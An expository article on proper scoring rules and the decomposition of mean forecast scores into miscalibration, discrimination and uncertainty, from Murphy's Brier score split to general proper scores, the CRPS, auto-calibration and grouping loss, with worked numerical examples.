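# The calibration-sharpness decomposition of probabilistic forecasts, from classification to regression and distributional prediction

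## Forecast distributions and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next year's inflation. When the outcome arrives, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into one number, the loss, and the average loss over many cases measures how good the forecasts were. The average loss can be high because the forecaster's probabilities do not match what happens, because she fails to tell one case from another, or because the outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The calibration-sharpness decomposition splits the average loss into these parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found the first such split in 1973, for yes-or-no events. The split is harder when the outcome is a number, because the forecast is then a whole curve.

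Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecast should be a distribution because forecasts rarely remove all uncertainty, and a distribution shows what remains. Distributions also help people make decisions, as an example from Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, shows. An official must choose a river level to protect against. Each extra metre of protection costs c, and each metre the river rises above the chosen level costs a larger amount l. The cheapest choice on average is the level that the river stays under with probability 1 − c/l. If c is a tenth of l, the official should choose the level with a 90% chance of not being exceeded. An official for whom c is half of l should choose the level with a 50% chance. Both can find their level from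 the same forecast distribution, but not from a single predicted value. Most machine learning models for numerical outcomes still predict only a single value, according to Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*.

### What a forecast distribution looks like

For a yes-or-no event, the distribution is one number, the probability p that the event happens. For several classes, it is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for a cold, normal or warm month.

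For a numerical outcome Y there are three common descriptions of the same thing:

- The distribution function F(z) is the probability that Y is at most z. It climbs from 0 to 1 as z increases.
- The density f(z) is the slope of F, and the area under it between two values is the probability that Y lands between them.
- The quantile function F⁻¹(α) runs the other way, from a probability level α to the smallest value z at which F(z) reaches α.

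A temperature forecast might be N(20, 4), the normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 4. Its distribution function equals 0.5 at 20 degrees, its density there is about 0.2, and its 0.9 quantile is about 22.6 degrees. The distribution function is the most general of the three. A rainfall forecast, for example, usually puts positive probability on exactly zero, so it has a distribution function but no ordinary density.

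Two words describe the quality of such forecasts. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes: of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% turn out wet. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecast distributions, which anyone can compute without seeing a single outcome. A forecaster can have the first and lack the second. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, and yet, as Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, point out, the announcement carries no information about any particular day. Meteorologists call this constant base-rate forecast the climatological forecast. (For numerical outcomes "calibrated" has several formal meanings of unequal strength.)

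### Proper scoring rules, entropy and divergence

Write S(F, y) for the loss when the forecast is F and the outcome is y, and S(F, G) for the expected loss when the outcome follows the distribution G. The scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

so that nobody can lower her expected loss by issuing something other than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G. Some authors treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality; Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that most recent work treats them as losses.

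Simple scoring rules can be improper. Suppose the loss for a rain forecast is the absolute difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a loss of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which she minimizes by reporting p = 1. Scores for density forecasts can have the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the "linear score", which is the forecast density at the outcome, with higher scores being better. If outcomes follow N(0, 1), forecasting that distribution scores about 0.28 on average. A uniform density between −0.5 and 0.5 scores about 0.38, even though 62% of outcomes fall outside that range, where it assigns zero probability.

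Every proper score comes with two companion quantities. The entropy H(G) = S(G, G) is the expected loss of the true distribution, and so the lowest expected loss that anyone can reach when outcomes follow G. The divergence d(F, G) = S(F, G) − H(G) is the extra expected loss from forecasting F instead. By definition, then,

S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G),

and propriety is just the statement that d is never negative. The decompositions all grow out of this line.

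Waghmare and Ziegel show that entropy is also concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its components. A forecaster who doesn't know which component the outcome comes from can therefore at best match the expected loss of one who does, and usually her loss is higher.

### Four scores

The Brier score dates from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no event with y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if not, it is the squared error (p − y)². A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. When the true probability is q, the expected loss is

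q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

with the entropy and the divergence standing side by side on the right. For several classes one adds up the squared errors of all the class probabilities. The forecast 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 costs 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38 if the middle class occurs. With two classes this sum is twice the yes-or-no version, a frequent source of mismatched numbers in the literature.

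The logarithmic score is −ln f(y) for a density forecast f or, for classes, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. The 70% rain forecast scores 0.357 on a wet day and 1.204 on a dry one. The score's entropy is Shannon entropy, and its divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The score depends only on the probability or density assigned to the outcome, so probability placed on nearby values doesn't improve it, and the loss is infinite if the assigned value is zero. It can also be exploited when density forecasts are scored on discrete data. Gneiting and Raftery recount that in a 2005 forecasting challenge it encouraged entrants to place artificially high spikes of density on the exact values that the outcomes could take.

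The pinball loss, or quantile loss, applies to a forecast q of a single quantile at level α:

L(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each unit by which q is too high costs 1 − α, and each unit by which it is too low costs α. Say the 0.9 quantile forecast for a river is 5 metres. If the river reaches 4 metres the loss is 0.1, and if it reaches 6 metres the loss is 0.9. Why does the true quantile minimise the expected loss? Raising q slightly adds cost at the rate 1 − α when the outcome lies below q and saves at the rate α when it lies above, and the two balance exactly where the probability of lying below is α. This is the flood official's problem again, with α = 1 − c/l. As a score for whole distributions the pinball loss is proper but not strictly so, because two distributions that share one quantile get the same loss.

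The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole distribution function with the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The indicator here is the distribution function of a perfect forecast, a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For example, a forecast gives 10 degrees probability 0.75 and 14 degrees probability 0.25, and the outcome is 11 degrees. Between 10 and 11, the forecast's distribution function is 0.75 and the step is 0, so this interval adds 0.75² × 1 = 0.5625. Between 11 and 14, the forecast's function is still 0.75 but the step is 1, so this interval adds 0.25² × 3 = 0.1875. The two functions are equal everywhere else, so the CRPS is 0.75 degrees.

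Part of the appeal of the CRPS is that it has the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as degrees for temperature. For a single-valued forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so single-valued and distributional forecasts can be compared on one scale. Laio and Tamea made this comparison for six-hour-ahead forecasts of the Tanaro river in northwest Italy during a flood in November 2002. The better of their two single-valued methods had a mean CRPS of 31.1 cubic metres per second, and the better of their two distributional methods had 23.6.

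| Score | Entropy of G | Divergence of F from G |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (probabilities p forecast, q true) | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| Logarithmic (densities f and g) | −∫ g(z) ln g(z) dz | ∫ g(z) ln(g(z)/f(z)) dz |
| Pinball at level α | expected loss of G's own α-quantile | ∫ (G(z) − α) dz, from G's α-quantile to F's |
| CRPS | ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz | ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz |

Two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite order, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data does not resolve the disagreement. Choosing a score therefore partly means deciding which errors matter.

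### The CRPS as a sum of simpler scores

For any threshold z, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, so (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² is the Brier score for that yes-or-no event. The CRPS is the integral of these Brier scores over all thresholds, and it is proper because the Brier score is proper at each threshold. In the temperature example, the Brier score was 0.5625 over one degree of thresholds and 0.0625 over three. Integrating the Brier score's entropy, q(1 − q), and its divergence, (p − q)², over thresholds, with q = G(z) and p = F(z), gives the entropy and divergence of the CRPS in the last row of the table.

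The second route goes through quantiles. Laio and Tamea averaged the flood official's loss over all ratios of protection cost to damage and found that the result was the CRPS. In terms of the pinball loss,

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ L(F⁻¹(α), y) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

To see why, suppose F has a density f and substitute α = F(z), so that dα = f(z) dz. The right-hand side becomes the integral of 2(1{y ≤ z} − F(z))(z − y) f(z) over z. Away from z = y, the factor 2(1{y ≤ z} − F(z)) f(z) is minus the derivative of (1{y ≤ z} − F(z))². Since z − y has derivative 1, integration by parts leaves the integral of (1{y ≤ z} − F(z))², which defines the CRPS. The boundary terms vanish if F has a finite mean.

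Conventions differ on where to put the factor 2. Laio and Tamea include it in the loss. Tyralis and Papacharalampous leave it out, so their loss at the median is half the absolute error. Arnold and colleagues also leave it out of the loss, but they omit it from the integral too, which gives half the CRPS. In the temperature forecast, the quantile is 10 for levels up to 0.75, and the loss without the factor is α. Above that level, the quantile is 14 and the loss is 3(1 − α). The integral over all levels is 0.28125 + 0.09375 = 0.375, which must be doubled to give the CRPS of 0.75.

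Both forms show that the CRPS weights every threshold and every quantile level equally. Laio and Tamea, who derived the quantile form, object to this. Half of their average covers cases where protection costs more than half of the damage, which they consider unrealistic for floods, and they would rather plot the loss against the cost ratio than reduce it to one number. That seems right for a user who knows her costs, but equal weighting is at least a neutral default for comparing forecast distributions in general.

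A third expression is convenient because it can be computed directly from a set of simulated values, without a formula for F. If X and X′ are independent draws from F, then CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

### Two forecasters of the same outcome

A small example from Gneiting and colleagues is useful for testing almost every idea about calibration and sharpness. A number m comes from N(0, 1), and the outcome Y then comes from N(m, 1). m can be thought of as the present state of the atmosphere and Y as tomorrow's weather. The ideal forecaster sees m and issues N(m, 1), the true distribution of Y given m. The climatological forecaster ignores m and always issues N(0, 2), the overall distribution of Y. Its variance is 2 because the variance of m and the variance of Y around m are both 1.

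Both expected losses are entropies. Given m, the outcome follows exactly the distribution that the ideal forecaster issues. Across all cases, it follows exactly the one that the climatological forecaster issues. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ the entropy of the CRPS is ½E|X − X′| = σ/√π, and that of the logarithmic score is ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½. With σ = 1 and σ = √2 this gives:

| | Ideal, N(m, 1) | Climatological, N(0, 2) |
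|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS | 0.564 | 0.798 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 1.419 | 1.766 |

In 10,000 simulated cases, Gneiting and colleagues found a mean CRPS of 0.56 for the forecast N(m, 1) and 0.78 for the climatological forecast N(0, 2). The mean logarithmic scores were 1.41 and 1.75. The climatological forecaster has the overall distribution of outcomes exactly right, so her extra expected CRPS of 0.234 comes entirely from ignoring m. This extra loss is also the average divergence of N(0, 2) from N(m, 1). It illustrates the concavity of entropy, because N(0, 2) is the mixture of all the distributions N(m, 1).

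These are averages, and the ranking can easily reverse in a single case. When m = 1, the ideal forecaster has a CRPS of 0.60 whether the outcome is 0 or 2, while the climatological forecaster has 0.33 if the outcome is 0 and 1.30 if it is 2.

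## Murphy's split of the Brier score for yes-or-no events

When the true probability of rain is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Nobody knows q for a particular day, but if a forecaster reuses the same few probabilities, we can take all the days with a 20% forecast, for example, and calculate the fraction that were wet. Replacing q with the observed fraction for each forecast probability, then averaging over all days, splits the forecaster's average score into the same two terms.

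The meteorologist Frederick Sanders (1963) was apparently the first to split the score this way, according to Yates (1982) in *External Correspondence*. Sanders's version had two terms. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split one of them in two, which gave the three-term form in common use today. The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, returned to two terms, which they called calibration and refinement.

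### Deriving the terms

Suppose the forecaster issued K different probabilities of rain over N days. She issued the probability pₖ on nₖ days, and it rained on a fraction qₖ of those nₖ days. Let the base rate r be the fraction of all N days with rain, and let y be 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one.

Start inside one group, where the forecast is always pₖ. Adding and subtracting qₖ before squaring gives

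(pₖ − y)² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + 2(pₖ − qₖ)(qₖ − y) + (qₖ − y)².

Now average over the days in the group. The term (pₖ − qₖ)² is the same every day. The cross term vanishes, because pₖ − qₖ is also the same every day and qₖ − y averages to zero, qₖ being the average of y. What remains is the average of (qₖ − y)², the variance of y within the group. A fraction qₖ of the days contribute (1 − qₖ)² and the rest contribute qₖ², which comes to qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its share of the days, gives the two-term form:

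mean Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first sum is the miscalibration term, MCB, and the second is the refinement.

To get from two terms to three, apply the same trick to y − r, the gap between the outcome and the base rate. Write it as (y − qₖ) + (qₖ − r), square it and average. The cross term vanishes again, for the same reason, and

r(1 − r) = Σ (nₖ/N) qₖ(1 − qₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − r)².

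Statisticians will recognise the total variance of the outcomes as the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The left-hand side is the uncertainty term, UNC, and the last sum is the discrimination term, DSC. So the refinement equals UNC − DSC, and

mean Brier score = MCB − DSC + UNC.

In a record of 100 days, the forecast chance of rain was 0.2 on 50 days, and it rained on 15 of them. On the other 50 days the forecast was 0.8, and it rained on 35. In the 0.2 group, each wet day adds 0.64 to the total score and each dry day adds 0.04, which gives 15 × 0.64 + 35 × 0.04 = 11. The 0.8 group also totals 11, because its 15 dry days add 0.64 each and its 35 wet days add 0.04 each. The mean Brier score is therefore 22/100 = 0.22.

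The observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, and the base rate is 0.5. Each forecast differs from its observed frequency by 0.1, so MCB is 0.1² = 0.01. Each observed frequency differs from the base rate by 0.2, so DSC is 0.2² = 0.04. UNC is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, as required. The cross term disappears. In the 0.2 group, for example, qₖ − y is −0.7 on 15 days and 0.3 on 35 days, and these add up to zero.

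*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains the two-term form in terms of sorting and labeling. A forecaster sorts days into bins and labels each bin with her stated probability. The refinement depends only on the sorting, and MCB measures how far the labels are from the observed frequencies. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Someone who forecasts 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has sorted perfectly, so her refinement is 0 and her Brier score of 1/16 is all MCB. Someone who forecasts 50% every day has labeled her single bin correctly but hasn't separated rainy days from dry ones, so her score of 1/4 is all refinement.

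Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by suitably randomising her forecasts. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

### The older names

| Term | Formula | Example | Sanders | Murphy | DeGroot and Fienberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
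| MCB | Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − qₖ)² | 0.01 | reliability | reliability | calibration |
| Refinement | Σ (nₖ/N) qₖ(1 − qₖ) | 0.21 | resolution | uncertainty minus resolution | refinement |
| DSC | Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − r)² | 0.04 | – | resolution | – |
| UNC | r(1 − r) | 0.25 | – | uncertainty | – |

"Resolution" can refer to two different quantities. A good forecaster wants Sanders's resolution to be small and Murphy's to be large. Yates avoids the confusion by putting the inventor's name in front of each. Whether a higher "refinement" score is better also depends on the convention. DeGroot and Fienberg treat scores as rewards, so a more refined forecaster earns a higher refinement score. Here scores are losses, so a more refined forecaster has a lower one.

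Reporting UNC as its own term separates the difficulty of the cases from the skill of the forecaster. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians with different patients. A has a better mean Brier score than B, 0.13 against 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's. UNC is therefore 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. A scored 0.04 worse than a forecast of 10% for every patient would have, while B scored 0.0175 better than a forecast of 45% for every patient. Sanders's two terms don't show this, because his resolution mixes difficulty with skill.

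### Three forecasts instead of three formulas

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter route to the same terms. It needs the mean scores of three forecasts:

- p, the original forecast
- q, the recalibrated forecast, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group
- r, the constant forecast, which states the base rate every day

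Writing B for the mean Brier score,

B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r).

The brackets are MCB and DSC, and B(r) is UNC. In the rain example, B(p) is 0.22, B(q) is 0.21 and B(r) is 0.25. Relabelling the two groups as 0.3 and 0.7 would have lowered the score by 0.01 (MCB), and the relabelled forecast scores 0.04 lower than the constant one (DSC). Murphy had already given part of this interpretation when he described his uncertainty term as the score of the sample relative frequencies.

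The equation holds for any loss, because B(q) and B(r) still cancel when another loss replaces B. The grouped derivation relied on expanding a square, and most losses are not squares. The logarithmic score, for instance, does not produce a (pₖ − qₖ)² term, but one can still use it to score the three forecasts. On the same 100 days, their mean logarithmic scores are 0.639, 0.611 and 0.693, so MCB is 0.028, DSC is 0.082 and UNC is 0.693. The Brier score is special, as Siegert points out, because the differences between scores are also squared distances that one can draw.

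The recipe can be applied to arbitrary scores, as Siegert says, but its terms have their intended meaning only if the score is proper. Under the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the improper loss described earlier, the original forecast has a mean loss of 0.38 and the recalibrated one 0.42, which makes MCB −0.04. A negative value makes no sense as a measure of miscalibration. It arises because correcting exaggerated probabilities increases this loss.

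The recipe also leaves two choices open, and the answer depends on them. Siegert took 27 years of forecasts, from 1983 to 2009, of the probability that Europe's summer would be warmer than the previous year's. The original forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.139, and the constant forecast had 0.241. He recalibrated them first with observed frequencies in five bins, and then with a fitted logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function of the stated probability:

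| Recalibration | Score after recalibration | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bins | 0.116 | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| Logistic curve | 0.128 | 0.010 | 0.113 |

The same forecasts look about twice as miscalibrated with bins as with the curve, though with only 27 summers, some of the apparent gain from binning may be noise. DSC changes by the same amount as MCB, so the total advantage over the constant forecast, about 0.10, doesn't depend on the method. Poor recalibration could produce a forecast that scores worse than the original, making MCB negative. Siegert's remedy is to keep the original forecast in that case and set MCB to zero.

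The other choice is the reference forecast. Siegert thinks the base rate is often a poor reference, because outcomes may have a trend or seasonal pattern that anybody could exploit. A better reference lowers UNC and DSC by the same amount and leaves MCB unchanged. The forecaster then gets credit in the three-term split only for what she adds to that reference.

In the long run, a user can recover the loss measured by MCB without knowing any meteorology, even though the observed frequencies are unknown until the record is complete. She replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the mean Brier score by as much as the correction in hindsight does, for any sequence of weather and forecasts.

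### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency qₖ against the forecast pₖ for each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. MCB is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of days in each group.

The rain example has two points, at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7). The left point lies above the diagonal, so rain was more frequent than the forecaster predicted. The right point lies below it, so rain was less frequent than she predicted. Her forecasts were too extreme, which is called overconfidence. Recalibration moves each point horizontally to the diagonal, to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7).

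The diagram can also show DSC, which is the weighted average squared vertical distance of the points from a horizontal line at the base rate, here 0.5. Both points are 0.1 from the diagonal and 0.2 from this line, which again gives 0.01 for miscalibration and 0.04 for DSC. The forecasts beat the constant forecast when the points' weighted average squared distance from the diagonal is smaller than that from the horizontal line.

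Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, draw the diagram for 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so that point lies above the diagonal. Most of the other points do too, so the forecasts were generally too low. The observed frequency was 100% in the two highest groups, but each contains only one forecast, so they hardly affect MCB and are weak evidence about calibration. A histogram of the forecasts belongs beside the diagram because it shows how many fall in each group, and Silva Filho and colleagues include one.

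A forecaster's diagram can follow the diagonal closely even when the forecasts discriminate imperfectly. Yates reprints a diagram for a Chicago weather forecaster who predicted precipitation 12 hours ahead. The points are close to the diagonal, so the forecaster's probabilities were trustworthy. But many of the points are at middling heights, whereas perfect discrimination would put every point at 0 or 1, so the forecasts often left it uncertain whether it would rain.

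### Constant, perfect and swapped forecasts

Extreme forecasters are a good check on what the terms measure. Suppose again that it rains on 50 of 100 days.

| Forecaster | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Says 1 before rain, 0 before dry days | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Says 0 before rain, 1 before dry days | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

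A constant forecaster's forecasts all fall in one group, whose observed frequency is the base rate, so DSC is zero whatever number she picks. Her choice affects only MCB. Meteorologists have called the base-rate forecast a "no skill" forecast, but Yates objects that finding the right constant can take knowledge. For example, a banker, unlike most other people, has a fair idea of how many personal loans end in default.

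The perfect forecaster has DSC equal to UNC, the largest value it can take, because each of her groups contains only wet days or only dry ones. A forecaster who always swaps rain and no rain has the same DSC for the same reason, even though her Brier score of 1 is the worst possible. If the aim is to measure information, I would call this a feature of the decomposition rather than a defect, because anyone who knows her habit can reverse her forecasts and be right every day. Her MCB of 1 measures the error that comes from taking her forecasts at face value.

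DSC is therefore blind to direction, and a user who takes forecasts at face value may want a number that isn't. Yates proposes the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which he regards as the heart of forecasting skill. It appears when one expands the mean squared difference without forming any groups:

mean Brier score = r(1 − r) + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − r)² − 2 × covariance.

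The covariance is 0.25 for the perfect forecaster and −0.25 for the swapper, which accounts for the whole gap between their scores. For the forecaster who said 0.2 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.06, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.22. The drawback of this version is that it has no separate term for miscalibration, because the variance, the mean and the covariance all depend on the stated probabilities.

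## The same split for any proper scoring rule

Siegert's method works for any loss. When the score is proper, the differences between mean scores that define MCB and DSC are also average divergences, so neither term can be negative. The proof holds for any outcome Y, including a class, a number or a vector.

### Deriving the identity

Let F be the forecast distribution, which varies from case to case. Let Q be the recalibrated forecast, which is the distribution of the outcome Y given F, taken over all cases with that same forecast. Let G be the overall distribution of Y. For yes-or-no events, F, Q and G reduce to the stated probability pₖ, the observed frequency qₖ and the base rate r.

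In the cases with a given forecast F, the outcome follows Q. The expected score in those cases is S(F, Q), which equals H(Q) + d(F, Q) by the definition of divergence. Averaging over all forecasts gives the two-term form:

E S(F, Y) = E d(F, Q) + E H(Q).

Now score the constant forecast G in the same cases. The same argument, with G in place of F, gives

E S(G, Y) = E d(G, Q) + E H(Q).

The left-hand side here is H(G), because across all cases the outcome follows G. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging, we get

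E S(F, Y) = E d(F, Q) − E d(G, Q) + H(G).

The terms on the right are MCB, DSC and UNC, in that order, and E H(Q) is the refinement.

The derivation assumes that the distribution of Y given F exists, which a standard theorem of probability guarantees when Y is a class, a number or a vector. It also assumes that the averages are finite, since otherwise the last step may subtract infinity from infinity. This would happen in the two-forecaster example if m came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The ideal forecast N(m, 1) would still have an expected CRPS of 0.564, but UNC and DSC would both be infinite.

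The equation also holds for improper scores. Properness only ensures that every divergence is at least zero, so an improper score could give a negative MCB in the rain example.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2018; first appeared in 2009) proves the identity for outcomes with finitely many possible values. DeGroot and Fienberg had already found a similar split for any proper score of a yes-or-no event. Others decomposed individual scores. Murphy did this for the squared error of mean forecasts in 1996, and Bentzien and Friederichs did it for quantile forecasts in 2014. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) gives a version that covers full distributions as well as single-number forecasts such as means and quantiles.

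### Auto-calibration

A forecast is auto-calibrated if Q always equals F. For a numerical outcome this means that

P(Y ≤ z | F) = F(z) for every z.

When forecasts are calibrated, temperatures on days with the forecast N(20, 4), for instance, follow N(20, 4). The miscalibration term (MCB) is then zero under every proper score.

The converse, that a zero MCB implies auto-calibration, holds only if the score is strictly proper. For example, suppose a forecaster knows m but issues N(m, 4) when the outcome follows N(m, 1). Under the pinball loss at level 0.5, her MCB is zero because that loss depends only on the forecast median, which is correct. Under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, her MCB is 0.318.

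Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe auto-calibration as the strongest notion of calibration that refers only to the forecast and the outcome. Weaker notions exist because auto-calibration is hard to check. But a forecaster can be auto-calibrated without knowing much. Bröcker shows that a forecast is auto-calibrated whenever it is the correct distribution of Y given some information. If several states of that information lead to the same F, the probability that Y is at most z is F(z) in each of them, and therefore also when averaged over them. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, illustrate this with the ideal and climatological forecasters, who are both auto-calibrated although only the ideal forecaster knows m.

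*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives one reason to condition on the forecast itself, which is that an evaluator often lacks access to the information the forecaster had. A stricter test would compare F with the distribution of Y given all of that information.

### The terms for three scores

Putting each score's entropy and divergence into the identity gives the following terms. For the Brier score, p, q and r are the forecast, recalibrated and base-rate probabilities.

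| Score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | E (p − q)² | variance of q | r(1 − r) |
| Logarithmic | average Kullback-Leibler divergence of F from Q | mutual information of F and Y | Shannon entropy of Y |
| CRPS | ∫ E (F(z) − Q(z))² dz | ∫ Var Q(z) dz | ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz |

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning F reduces the entropy of Y. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The CRPS row is the Brier row integrated over thresholds z, with q replaced by Q(z), the probability that Y ≤ z given the whole forecast rather than just the number F(z).

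For the ideal forecaster, MCB is zero and DSC is ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats, or half a bit. Her expected logarithmic score is therefore 0 − 0.347 + 1.766 = 1.419. Under the CRPS, the same split is 0 − 0.234 + 0.798 = 0.564.

Pohle adds forecasters who know something about m but use it badly. One gets the sign of m wrong. Another sees m only with an error e and treats what she sees as if it were m itself. If e also comes from N(0, 1), the logarithmic scores are:

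| Forecaster | Forecast | MCB | DSC | UNC | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(m, 1) | 0 | 0.347 | 1.766 | 1.419 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.766 | 1.766 |
| Sign-reversed | N(−m, 1) | 2 | 0.347 | 1.766 | 3.419 |
| Noisy | N(m + e, 1) | 0.297 | 0.144 | 1.766 | 1.919 |

The sign-reversed forecaster is the numerical counterpart of the forecaster who swaps rain and no rain. Her DSC equals the ideal forecaster's, and her poor score is entirely due to MCB.

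The noisy forecaster is a more realistic case. She scores worse than the climatological forecaster, but her forecasts still carry 0.144 nats of information, which the scores alone don't show. Half of the variance in what she sees is error, so when she issues N(m + e, 1), the outcome follows N((m + e)/2, 1.5). If she issued that distribution instead, her score would fall to 1.622, better than the climatological forecaster's.

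MCB and DSC can be written as differences between mean scores, as in Siegert's recipe, or as average divergences, as in the table. Outcomes appear only in the score differences. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prefer the divergence form for mean forecasts, partly because it is robust to heavy tails in the outcomes. This advantage is smaller in practice because an evaluator still needs outcomes to estimate the recalibrated forecast.

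### The difficulty of knowing Q

The algebra does not require outcomes to be classes, but the evaluator has to know Q, which is harder to learn when outcomes are numerical. For a yes-or-no event, F and Q are single numbers, and a forecaster who rounds her probabilities will issue each value many times. When the outcome is numerical, F and Q are whole distributions, and the evaluator has to learn how Q depends on F from a record in which the same forecast may never occur twice.

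An example from Resin and colleagues shows how badly simple grouping can fail. A forecaster draws n values at random from G, the overall distribution of outcomes, and issues a forecast that gives each value probability 1/n. Weather centres similarly run a model several times and treat the results as a sample of possible outcomes, but this forecaster's draws are unrelated to the day's outcome. Although the forecasts differ every day, Q is always G, so DSC is zero.

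At a threshold z, her forecast probability is the fraction of her n draws that are at most z, which has mean G(z) and variance G(z)(1 − G(z))/n. Integrating this variance over z gives her MCB under the CRPS, H(G)/n. With ten draws from N(0, 2), her MCB is 0.080 and her expected CRPS is 0.080 − 0 + 0.798 = 0.878.

Suppose an evaluator has only the record and groups identical forecasts, as Murphy did. Because no two forecasts are identical, every group contains one day. The distribution of outcomes in each group puts all its probability on that day's outcome, so the recalibrated forecast has a CRPS of zero. The evaluator therefore estimates MCB as the entire mean score, about 0.88 instead of 0.08. The estimate of DSC is about 0.80 instead of zero, so forecasts with no information appear to discriminate perfectly. Arnold and colleagues call such a decomposition degenerate and note that forecasts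 are typically distinct in practice.

The more numbers it takes to describe a forecast, the more data one needs to find enough similar forecasts. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it is why Pohle estimates the terms only for single-number forecasts. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) calls auto-calibration "generally prohibitively difficult to assess in practice". Usable splits of the CRPS therefore replace Q with something easier to estimate.

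### Grouping loss

Even a perfect estimate of Q would not show how much information the forecaster threw away. Suppose she bases F on some features X, such as a patient's age and test results. Patients with different features can receive the same forecast, and their true risks may differ. Write Q_X for the distribution of Y given X. Scoring the recalibrated forecast Q separately for each value of X splits the refinement in the same way as before:

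E H(Q) = E d(Q, Q_X) + E H(Q_X).

The expected score then becomes

E S(F, Y) = E d(F, Q) + E d(Q, Q_X) + E H(Q_X).

Kull and Flach introduced this split for classifiers in 2015. The middle term is the grouping loss, the part of the score that comes from giving different cases the same forecast. They call the sum of MCB and the grouping loss the epistemic loss, and the last term the irreducible loss. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) restates this terminology. A forecast that made perfect use of X would have only the irreducible loss.

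Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally large subgroups. The event happens to 90% of one subgroup and 10% of the other, and the forecast is 50% for everyone. This base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is 40 percentage points off in every case:

| Score | MCB | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected score |
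|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

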